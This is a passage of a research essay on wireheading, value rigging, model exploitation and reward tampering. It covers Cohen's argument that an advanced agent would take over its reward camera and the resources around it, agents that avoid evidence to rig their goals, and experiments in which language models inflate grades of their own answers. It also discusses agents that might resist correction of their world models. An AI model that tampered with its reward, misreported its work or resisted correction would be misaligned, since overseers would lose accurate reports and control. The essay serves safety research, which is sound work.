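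Suppose a child knows that the mother will say "banker", and that asking her loses the child 1 point by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. The child still asks, because the 10 − 1 = 9 points from banking are more than the 1 available from medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice of this kind.

A riggable agent may also avoid asking what its goal should be. In a small simulated grid, an agent could walk to some money, which is the banker's goal, or to a stethoscope, which is the doctor's, and it could ask a parent first. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it asked neither. Its learning process gave each career a probability of one half until it asked, so it valued the money at half of 10 and took it, for a nominal score of 4.9. It knew that asking would have made it adopt the doctor's standard, by which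 it scored −0.1 and could have scored 0.9. An agent with a fixed utility function has no reason to turn down evidence that is so easy to get, but this agent did because the evidence would change the standard by which it scores itself.

The consistency rule, like an unriggable process, prevents an agent from shifting the odds, but this isn't enough over several steps. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal it will receive. The odds that it will want white to win are one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent reverses the goal, it will want its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve than winning.

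The robot with the piano could do something similar. A sensor that swaps 1 and 0 passes the consistency rule, because the two functions are equally likely, but the robot would learn from it the opposite of what its owner wants. The robot gains nothing from the swap if it has only one action to take, but it might gain something if it takes later actions that depend on what it has learned.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore want the stronger property, in which the right goal is a fact about the environment that the agent can discover but not affect. They show that a counterfactual can give any learning process this property. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent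 on.

The drawback is that the designers have to decide a great deal beforehand. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is awkward because designers usually want to be able to correct a goal they got wrong. Someone also has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms of the agent's model.

### The message and what it stands for

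All of these designs assume that the agent treats a reward as evidence about something else. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a capable agent may conclude that there is nothing else. Cohen sets out the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with an imaginary box that shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: the reward is the number on the box, or the reward is the number the camera sees. The argument has six premises:

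1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis about the box.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. Some plan open to the agent would give it lasting control over what the camera sees.
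6. An agent much more capable than people will beat them in a contest for that control, if winning is possible.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent will run a test, for example by holding a number on a piece of paper in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. The agent then wants to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible. Given the last two assumptions, it will take control of the camera and of everything that could threaten that control. Cohen concludes that the agent would use even the energy people need for growing food, because it can always make its control slightly more secure.

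A short calculation shows how much premises 2 to 4 can affect the decision to test whether the reward comes from the camera. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, a test takes one step and earns nothing, and control of the camera would earn 1 per step if the reward comes from it. Over 1,000 steps, the agent gives up 0.6 by testing and gains 0.4 × 999, or about 400, if the hypothesis is true. It should test once it gives the hypothesis a probability above 0.15 per cent. Over five steps, the gain is only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and the threshold is 37.5 per cent.

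No test can refute the idea that the reward is the goal, but designers could try to make it less plausible. They might hold paper in front of the camera themselves during training and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. The agent could then conclude that its goal is the number the camera records except when someone presses the button. Cohen acknowledges that enough exceptions might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and would like people to study this.

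Everitt and Hutter acknowledge in their appendix that the consistency rule doesn't rule out wireheading either, unless the designers keep functions that value the reported reward out of the candidate set.

An agent that behaves as Cohen's argument predicts has an accurate model of the box, the camera and the paper. It is wrong only about what is good, and by its own standards that belief has passed every test too.

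### Which goal would training produce?

Cohen gives some of the replies himself. Premise 3 fails for an agent that only plays simulated chess, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes the Earth and a computer running the game. Premise 4 fails for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards, though an agent that cares about the next hour might break the clock that ends the hour. Designers could defeat premise 5 by sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it and making it care only about rewards received before the door opens. They could also make the agent pessimistic, so that it rates each plan by the worst prediction among the hypotheses that fit its past. The agent would then rate covering the camera much lower because of the box hypothesis.

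A more basic objection is that training may not produce an agent that asks where its reward comes from. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot that is rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin was probably processing information about rubbish and bins before each reward, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them.

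Turner also answers the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, noting that training selects equally strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. A robot that has come to value tidiness could also foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to value the button instead. Because it judges plans by its present values, it would leave the button alone.

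Cohen replies that training can't fix the whole goal of an agent with broad abilities. Someone who plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what counts as success in each one, and can do so only from something observable, such as the score. The agent can interfere with whatever observation it treats as information about its goal. For a chatbot, that observation might be a user saying that an answer is perfect. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

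Most of this disagreement seems to be about premise 3. Turner shows that reward is one of many goals that fit the training, which defeats the claim that reward-seeking is the default but doesn't make it unlikely. The objection also seems weaker for agents with varied training, because tidying a room, solving a maze and writing a sonnet have little in common except that someone rewards them. Turner grants that a broad curriculum may strengthen thoughts about reward for this reason. His argument also addresses model-free training, where the agent doesn't plan with an explicit model, while Cohen's agent is a planner.

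*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites findings that several frontier models, partway through training, reasoned explicitly and without being prompted about what the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, would reward. A model can reason about the grader without valuing its score above everything else, just as a student who cares about history also thinks about what the examiner wants. But the findings remove one reason for optimism, which was that training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen.

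### Pointing to values that nobody can write down

Abram Demski's 2017 post *Stable Pointers to Value* describes what these proposals have in common. If designers have the right utility function, they can have the agent score futures with it, as Dewey's agents do, and the agent gains nothing by changing the function. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when designers can't write the function down and can only point to it, for example as "whatever this person wants". An agent with that goal could change the person into someone easy to please, so the designers need a pointer that stays fixed on the person's values while the agent acts.

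Demski shows that the hard problem can return even when the designers define the agent's utility function exactly. An agent may be logically uncertain about its utility function, meaning that the definition determines the answer but the agent can't complete the calculation, just as most people are uncertain about the billionth digit of pi. Suppose the function is defined as what an idealised human society would decide after long deliberation. The agent can't simulate that society, so it has to estimate the decision.

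Suppose the agent works out that the imagined society would build a simulation of the real world containing an exact copy of the agent. The copy runs the same program, so it chooses whatever the agent chooses. If the copy could break out and control the society's deliberation, the agent's choice would help determine its own utility function. The agent could then choose so as to make that function easy to satisfy, without tampering with a sensor or wire or altering any part of itself.

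Suppose the society would choose either a demanding goal, which the agent can meet to a degree of 0.6, or a trivial one, which is always met in full. The agent thinks the two are equally likely, so honest work has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. Seizing control of the deliberation has a value of 1 if it guarantees the trivial goal, so the agent prefers to do that.

Demski suggests that the agent should ignore how its choice influences its estimate of the utility function and count only the choice's effects on the real world. The probability of each goal then stays at one half for every plan. If seizing control does nothing for the demanding goal, it is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and honest work is worth more. The consistency rule leads to the same kind of formula, in which C(u) doesn't depend on the action.

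This is an example of indifference, as described in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). One aim of the methods in that paper is to let rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. Demski notes that the approach here also resembles causal decision theory, which rates actions only by what they cause. In this case, rating actions that way keeps the agent from rigging its own values.

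A drawback of indifference is that an agent that ignores its influence on the deliberation has no reason to protect it from others, just as it has no reason to corrupt it. Demski also doubts that a single design change could solve the hard problem, the way one solves the easy problem.

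## Learned world models that err in the agent's favour

An agent can come to rely on a world model that errs in its favour even when no part of the agent gains from a false model. Many agents learn their world models from data, and a learned model is always wrong somewhere. If the agent improves its behaviour by trying out plans in the model, plans that benefit from the model's mistakes look better than they are, and the agent tends to settle on them. Researchers call this model exploitation.

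The risk is most direct for agents that train in imagination, a method that *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically. A learned dynamics model generates imagined runs, a learned reward model scores them, and the agent adjusts its policy to raise the scores without interacting with the real environment. This greatly reduces the costly trial and error a robot needs. But a plan that works only because of a mistake in the model will keep working each time the agent rehearses it in imagination.

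David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2018. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, credits them with showing that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by its own learned model. One of their agents practised dodging fireballs in such a "dream" of a video game. It found ways of moving that stopped the dreamed monsters from firing, but these didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the dream more random, which made the trick unreliable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the term "model exploitation" to their work and a 2019 paper, though engineers had written about "model bias" since at least the early 2010s.

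### How a search finds the model's mistakes

A model can be right on average about every plan and still mislead a planner that picks the best-looking one. Suppose the real values of the available plans average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The model's estimate of each plan is off by a random error, also with a standard deviation of 10, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. If all these quantities follow a normal distribution, the averages are as follows:

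| Plans compared | Estimated value of the chosen plan | Real value of the chosen plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 |

A plan ranks first partly because it is good and partly because it is overrated. Searching through more plans still helps, since the real value of the chosen plan rises down the table, but the overestimate also grows, from zero to about 23. If the errors were twice as large, the top-ranked of 1,000 plans would have an estimated value of 122.5 and a real value of 64.5.

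Rehearsing the plan more often doesn't remove the overestimate. Timor and colleagues prove that random noise in the reward, if it averages to zero, leaves the agent's policy updates correct on average, and that more imagined runs reduce the variance of those updates. No amount of averaging removes a systematic bias in the reward. The errors in the table are systematic, because the model gives the same wrong estimate each time it evaluates the same plan.

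Real models also tend to be wrong in particular states, usually those where data were scarce, and a planner can steer towards them. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. But a model with large errors can still produce a good policy if the policy never visits the states where those errors occur. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will perform with it.

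The error was in the model before the agent made its plan, so this isn't map falsification. When the agent carries out the plan, it gets less reward than the model predicted. If it keeps acting and learning, it collects data on the plans it overrated, which gives it a chance to correct the model. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't do this because it never collects new data.

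### Keeping reward out of the model

Training could make the problem worse by adding errors in the agent's favour to the world model. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which indicate how a small change to each adjustable number in the network would change a score. The predicted reward of an imagined run depends on the numbers in both the policy and the world model. If training changed both sets to raise the predicted reward, the world model would learn to predict more reward than the agent would actually get, much as the flood predictor learned to predict that the river never rises.

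The Dreamer agents, a well-known series that learns in imagination, have a barrier against this. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, gave the first version separate parameters for the world model, the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates long-run value. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent draws sequences from its recorded experience and adjusts the world model to fit them, including the rewards.
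2. It imagines runs that start from recorded states, then adjusts its choice of actions to raise their estimated value. The world model stays fixed during this step.
3. It acts in the environment and adds what happens to its recorded experience.

In the second step, the gradient passes backwards through the model's predictions to the actions, but it does not change the model.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which keeps the separation. Its world model learns to reconstruct inputs and to predict rewards, the end of an episode, and its own next internal representation. Training penalises the model for predicting too much reward as well as too little, and no part of its training score goes up because the imagined future is high in reward.

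*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) notes that, with the world model fixed, the gradients for actions and values don't affect its representations. *DreamFormer* (2026), which applies the method to robots that follow written instructions, fixes the model to prevent such changes. The barrier also protects against wishful thinking, whether or not the designers intended this. *Partial Agency* uses "stop-gradients", the programmers' term for blocking a training signal in this way, as one of several names for optimisation that runs in only one direction.

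The barrier stops reward from changing the model, but the agent can still search the fixed model for overrated plans. In the first Dreamer, the gradient even directs the search towards them. Hafner and colleagues also found that, at the start of training, the randomly initialised reward and value networks could predict large rewards that didn't exist, which delayed learning. They solved this by initialising the output weights of both networks to zero.

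### A model trained to be optimistic

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues objected that engineers usually train a model for accuracy and then judge it by how well the agent performs, although a more accurate model doesn't always give a better policy. Their method, Mismatched No More, deliberately trains the model and the policy on one shared objective, which rises when imagined runs earn more reward and when they look more realistic.

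The model that best meets this objective is deliberately optimistic. If p is the real probability of a run and R is its total reward, which has to be positive, the best model gives the run the probability

q = p · R / (average of R over real runs)

Suppose an unprotected house earns 10 on a dry night and 1 on a night with a flood. The real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so the real average is 7.3. The optimistic model raises the probability of a dry night to 0.7 × 10 / 7.3, or 0.96, and lowers that of a flood to 0.04. An agent that relied on this model would expect to earn 9.6.

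The shared objective prevents the overestimate by changing the reward as well. In this one-step case, the agent receives log R + log(p/q), which lowers the reward for any outcome that the model makes more likely than it really is. The dry night gives log 10 + log(0.7/0.96), and the flood gives log 1 + log(0.3/0.04). Without rounding, both equal log 7.3, so the agent expects to earn 7.3. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the corrected score never exceeds the logarithm of the real expected reward, whatever model the agent uses. An accurate model would give log 5.0 here, which also avoids an overestimate but is further from the real value.

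The real probability p is unknown, so they train a classifier to tell real transitions from the model's and use its output to estimate p/q. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal.

Eysenbach and colleagues trained a model in a simulated grid where random drift could push the agent in any direction. The model learned to predict drift that was biased towards the goal. The agent using it learned faster than one that used the correct model, even though both policies were tested under the real drift. In another grid, the researchers limited the model to one prediction for each block of nine squares, so it could not represent the walls precisely. The agent with the correction kept away from the walls and reached the goal, while the agent without it tried to walk through a wall and never arrived.

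The optimism was easy to see on simulated robots. In one model, a puck slid towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it, and in another, a running robot was more likely to stay upright after tripping. For these tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the correction from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration and hurt performance. Dropping it also removed the guarantee. The resulting agent still performed about as well as a standard method with a model trained for accuracy on three locomotion tasks, and better on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, the standard method produced very large value estimates, which suggests that its policy was exploiting its model.

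Exploitation can therefore be a bigger problem for a model trained for accuracy than for one with some optimism built in, at least when a classifier keeps the optimistic model realistic. The result doesn't support training a model on predicted reward alone, because nothing would then keep its predictions consistent with the evidence.

This is closer to map falsification than searching for existing errors is. For systems that learn by trial and error, the test is whether false beliefs persist through training because they raise the score. The bent drift and the sliding puck partly meet this test because they persist by raising predicted reward, but the same objective penalises the model for being unrealistic, and the designers wanted the optimism to aid learning.

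### Treating luck as a choice

An agent with a perfectly accurate model can also be too optimistic if it plans as though it could choose how chance events turn out. This can happen in control as inference, an approach Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial. The agent treats higher utility as a higher probability of "success", assumes that success occurred, and infers which actions probably led to it.

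The inference goes wrong when success also depended on luck. If the house by the river came through the night unprotected and undamaged, the river was probably low. That is sound as hindsight, but an agent that plans this way assumes the river will be low because it wants it to be. In mathematical terms, it scores an action by

log Σₛ P(s | a) · exp(u(s))

instead of by the expected utility Σₛ P(s | a) · u(s). With utility equal to negative cost, leaving the house unprotected scores log(0.7 × e⁰ + 0.3 × e⁻¹⁰⁰), or about −0.36. The flood almost disappears from the sum. Sandbags score −10, so the agent leaves them in the shed, although the expected utilities are −30 and −10.

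The size of the mistake depends on the units. If the designer divides all costs by 100, the scores become −0.21 without sandbags and −0.10 with them, and the agent lays the sandbags. The agent is most reckless when the stakes are large in the units used. Levine's remedy is to fix the probabilities of chance events at the model's values and let the inference change only the actions. The agent then compares expected utilities again, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

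Eysenbach and colleagues show the effect by comparing their method, Mismatched No More, with VMBPO, an earlier method that also trains the model and policy together but leaves out the logarithm of the reward. VMBPO maximises an upper bound on expected reward, which amounts to adding a bonus for variance. In their test, the agent could move left or right. The state on the right gave slightly more reward, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time, so going left was better on average. The agent trained with Mismatched No More went left, while the one trained with VMBPO went right and received less reward.

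This can happen even when the predictive model is accurate. The model can give the flood its correct probability of 0.3 while the planner scores the plan without using that figure. The model becomes wrong only if training then adjusts it to match the optimistic inference.

### Why almost every imperfect model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the failure by how a model ranks policies. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state after each action, and J_T(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect if the environment follows T, with later rewards counting for less. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

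J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real world and T′ is the agent's model, the agent prefers the policy that is really worse.

In the flood example, laying sandbags every night costs 10 and never laying them costs 30. If the model's probability of a high river is 5 per cent, the predicted cost of never laying them is 5, which reverses the ranking. At 20 per cent, the predicted cost is 20, which is also wrong but doesn't change the ranking of these two policies.

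With more policies to compare, the model's ranking almost never matches the real one. Suppose the house also has a pump, and a policy sets the chance of using each precaution on a given night. Each percentage point added to the chance of using sandbags gains 2 in the real world but only 1 in the model, while each point added to the chance of pumping gains 1 in both. Raising the chance of sandbags by 2 points and cutting the chance of pumping by 3 gains 4 and loses 3 in the real world, a net improvement. In the model, the same change gains 2 and loses 3, so the agent rejects it.

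The general proof, which assumes a finite number of states and actions, follows the same idea. At any policy, the real world and the model each have a direction of steepest improvement. If these directions differ, some small change helps in one and hurts in the other, which produces a reversal. If they agree throughout even a small region, the mathematical form of J forces the two rankings to agree everywhere. So if a set of policies contains some policy and all slight variations on it, two models are exploitable on that set unless they rank every policy identically or one rates all policies equally.

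Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't rule out a reversal, since the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within some distance of the best. It applies to the set of all nearly deterministic policies too. But the theorem shows only that a reversal exists, and that reversal may be tiny or may involve two policies that no agent would consider. For example, if the set contains only policies within 0.5 of the best in the real world, no reversal within it can cause a loss of more than 0.5. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

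### The difference from reward hacking

The definition is adapted from the one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, with transition models in place of reward functions. In reward hacking, the agent correctly predicts what will happen, but the stated goal is wrong. Model exploitation comes from wrong predictions, so it can happen even when the goal is exactly right.

The mathematics also differs. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, but it depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way, because each transition affects all those after it. This matters when the agent has only a finite list of policies. Apart from some degenerate cases, a designer can then always find a reward function that differs nontrivially from the true one but never reverses its ranking of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample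 to the corresponding claim about transition models, but does not settle which finite lists are safe.

Every case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking, in which a wrong reward function reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the real environment. But some cases of reward hacking have no matching case of model exploitation. Suppose one reward function rewards each press of a red button and another rewards each press of a blue one, whatever state the world is in. The two functions give opposite rankings of an agent that always presses red and one that always presses blue. No mistake about what the buttons do could reverse the ranking, because the reward depends only on which button is pressed.

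### How far ahead a model can safely plan

Since exact agreement is out of reach, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable only if each prefers a different policy by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces after any action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If γ is the discount factor, the agent in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. No reversal can be larger than ε on both sides as long as

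1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

A simpler and slightly stricter rule is that the horizon must stay below √(ε/δ). With ε at 1, a model that misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability is safe for 11 steps. To be safe for 101 steps, it may misplace only 0.01 per cent. A horizon about ten times longer requires a model a hundred times more accurate, because errors build up over more steps and affect more later reward.

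The condition is hard to meet for agents that people build. The 2023 Dreamer has a discount factor of 0.997, so its horizon is about 333 steps. For an agent with that horizon and rewards from 0 to 1, ruling out reversals larger than a tenth of the maximum total reward would require δ below about 0.0003, even for the action that the model predicts least accurately. A learned model of a complex video game is unlikely to meet that standard in every state, yet Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft. The rule gives a horizon that is safe for any pair of models with that much error, but it doesn't show that a longer horizon will fail.

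### Repairing the model with human judgement

The usual defence against exploitation is to penalise plans that enter situations where the model is uncertain, an approach called pessimism. This also keeps the agent away from good but unfamiliar plans. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose correcting the model instead by asking people which of two imagined runs looks more physically realistic. People notice at once when an object passes through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves.

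The wording of the question matters. In one of their illustrations, one run reaches the goal of a maze in three steps by clipping through a wall, while another takes seven steps to go around it. Someone asked which run is better at the task may pick the shorter one, which would reinforce the error, whereas someone asked which is more realistic will pick the longer one.

Training then makes the realistic run more probable under the model. If ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a run, the method takes the chance that a person prefers run A to run B to be

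1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

If ℓ is −6 for the run around the wall and −4 for the run through it, the formula gives a 12 per cent chance that a person prefers the run around the wall. When the person does prefer it, training adjusts the model to raise that probability.

One preference carries little information, so the basic method needed about a million of them to match what a model learns from 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW needs fewer labels because it collects them for situations in which several separately trained models disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of transitions that a model predicted correctly from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the same number of questions started from random situations. In 20-by-20 mazes the share rose less, from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent for random situations. In Sokoban, a puzzle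 about pushing boxes, targeted labels improved the model, while 100,000 labels on random situations made it worse.

The labels came from a program that knew the true rules, so the experiments don't show how well real people's answers would work. The main results measure the model's accuracy, not how well an agent performs after training in the repaired version. Disagreement between models also can't reveal a mistake they all share.

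### Discounting imagined success

A robot's world model may be a video generator, which can produce a convincing film of a task that the robot would fail. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a second network to estimate how far each short piece of imagined video departs from reality. They generate video from the actions in real recordings and compare it with what the camera saw, using measures of image content, depth, motion and picture quality. The network learns to predict the combined result as a score H, from 0 for faithful to 1 for badly hallucinated, without needing the real footage. The policy then trains on the reward

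(1 − α · H) · R

where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Chen and colleagues tested the policy on three sets of simulated tasks. The percentages of successful attempts were:

| Tasks | Before training in imagination | Trained without the score | Trained with the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
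| Average | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

Most of the average improvement came from training in imagination, even with hallucinations included. Using the score added another 2.8 points, with a clear gain on one set of tasks and a small loss on another. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to a penalty that was too weak, since raising α from 0.3 to 1 brought the result on the Goal tasks to 66.2 per cent. They are inconsistent about whether they chose α separately for each set, but the 61.6 per cent in the main results matches their result with α fixed at 0.3.

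On a real robot, with 20 attempts at each of two tasks, the policy succeeded 27 times out of 40 before this training, 29 times after training with the earlier method that HaWMPO builds on, and 32 times after training with HaWMPO. The difference of three successes between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

On 50 video clips that people had labelled, the hallucination detector scored a hallucinated clip higher than one without hallucinations about 94 per cent of the time. A measure of picture quality alone ranked such pairs correctly only 31 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is no evidence that the events in it could happen.

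The penalty leaves room for exploitation. With α at 0.3, a completely hallucinated success still earns 70 per cent of the reward, which is better than a failure without hallucination. The detector is also a learned model, so a policy that trains against it for long enough may find hallucinations that the detector misses.

### Comparing predicted and actual returns

A direct test for exploitation is to compare the agent's predicted return with its actual return. Spieler and Behnke (2026) did this in *Dream-MPC* for a planner that takes five candidate plans, improves each by following the gradient through the learned model, carries out the first action of the best one, then replans. They tested it on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They describe the differences between predicted and actual returns as "quite small" and suggest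 that the short planning horizon and constant replanning may explain this.

This evidence comes from a single task, on which that version of the agent averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000, though an agent can forecast a poor result accurately. Spieler and Behnke note that models of other environments may be less accurate. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, they found that an existing planner called TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them by the end, so errors don't always favour the agent.

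The planner also compares only 5 candidate plans, while TD-MPC2's usual planner samples 512 and refines them six times. This gives it fewer chances to find a plan the model overrates, but also fewer to find a good one. When Spieler and Behnke put their planner into trained TD-MPC2 agents, it scored lower on average than the usual planner on all three groups of tasks, so the wider search gained more from finding better plans than it lost to any exploitation.

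They also found that disagreement among the agent's value estimates was a usable warning sign. In the dog task, episodes with more disagreement tended to have much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. Disagreement was less closely correlated with the actual error in the estimates, at between 0.46 and 0.68.

### When an agent would resist the repair

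The agents in these experiments have no motive to keep their errors, because their models cover mazes, robots and pendulums but not their own training. An agent that could foresee a correction to its model might resist it, for the same reason that a TI-considering agent may protect its predictive model. If its model contained the false gap in the maze wall, the agent would expect the correction to add four steps to every run.

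Even then, it wouldn't be falsifying its map, since it would sincerely believe in the gap and expect to walk through it.

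## Whether trained agents would falsify their maps, and whether that would be dangerous

The agents in those experiments could exploit mistakes in a model but could not interfere with their own scores or observations. Three other experiments let agents do this, and in each, some agents collected reward while neglecting the task. It is harder to tell whether their maps became false, because an agent can earn an undeserved score or give a misleading report while its map stays accurate.

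### Language models that grade their own answers

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes an experiment in which two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In the control version, an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward. In the second version, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third version, the model's grade for its own answer was used as the reward.

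The best policy in the third version is to write anything and give it a 1. If honest answers deserve 0.6 on average, this policy earns an extra 0.4 per round.

Llama came close to this policy on the summaries. Its reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. In the control version, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 on the summaries and 0.20 on the film reviews. When the grade didn't affect the reward, the excess on the summaries was still about 0.55, so more than half of the 0.92 could have arisen without any incentive. Measuring accuracy by word overlap also penalises good summaries that use different words, so some of the excess may not be overconfidence. The film reviews are clearer evidence, because their excess appeared only when the grade set the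 reward.

Training rewarded the models for writing a high number, and the experiment didn't test whether they also came to believe their answers were better. If the grades expressed a belief, this would be map falsification, since the inflated belief would have persisted because it raised the score. An experiment could test this by letting the model revise a summary before an outside grader marked it, since a model that thought its summary was perfect would leave it alone.

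Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper and still do much of its work. The experiment was small, and the tampering was about as simple as it could be, because the prompt asked for a grade and the models didn't have to discover what set their reward.

### Agents that could reset their own needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied a simulated agent with three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows until the agent does something to relieve it. The agent's overall drive is the sum of their squares,

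D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and its internal reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. Since D starts at 0.75 and can't go below 0, the agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs in an episode. If D rises, the reward is negative, so relieving the needs again only wins back what their growth has cost. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 per step, then 40 steps after a full reset each need will have reached 0.25 and D will be about 0.19. A second reset earns 0.19, which is exactly what the agent lost during those 40 steps.

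The agent also had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Solving this task quickly earned a reward of nearly 1. In some training runs, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. The agents then solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. They solved a second task in none of 20 runs with the reset and in all 20 without it.

The agents could have earned more reward by solving the task than by abandoning it. An episode that doesn't solve the task can earn at most 0.75, while Metoyer found solutions worth at least 1.46 on each of the 200 layouts he sampled for the first task. These solutions used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. The theoretical arguments about delusion boxes concern agents that choose the best plan by their own measure, but these agents failed to find that plan.

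The agents chose actions almost at random rather than pressing the reset constantly. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. When the needs grew slowly, they used the reset on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, below the 14 per cent expected from choosing randomly among seven actions. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the agents already got almost all the available relief by acting nearly at random, and that frequent small rewards masked the rare reward for reaching the goal.

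Charging the agent for each reset restored the task:

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the task, out of 20 | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

When each reset carried a penalty of 0.01, agents typically used it 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.27. At 0.1 per reset, the same habit would have lost them 2.7, more than an agent could earn in an episode. Agents with no needs, trained only on the task reward, solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. A satisfaction signal that agents could reset without penalty was therefore worse than no signal. The same signal helped when agents could not reset it, and they solved the task in all 20 runs.

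Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before training and reports that 9 failed. He had expected agents to keep resetting at a penalty of 0.1 and to solve the task in only 3 of 20 runs. He had also predicted that many agents would learn the task and then lose it to the reset, but only 7 of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed showed this pattern. The reset seems mostly to have kept agents from learning the task rather than made competent agents lose it.

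Other failed predictions concerned "farming", in which an agent without the reset repeatedly picks up and drops the key to relieve one need. A formula for how tempting farming should be didn't predict how often agents did it. Farming also didn't persist in the second task, where Metoyer had expected it in 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate.

The agents' view of the room didn't change when they used the reset. A locked door still looked locked. The reset changed the numbers that the reward function used to calculate relief. These numbers normally carry some information, since a sudden fall in the need to open doors means that a door has just opened. After a reset, they no longer matched events, but nothing suggests that the agents believed the door was open. The learning method was model-free, so there was no explicit map to inspect. Metoyer used only one configuration of this method,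 apart from a few variations, so other learners might find the better plan.

### A bucket that makes tomatoes look watered

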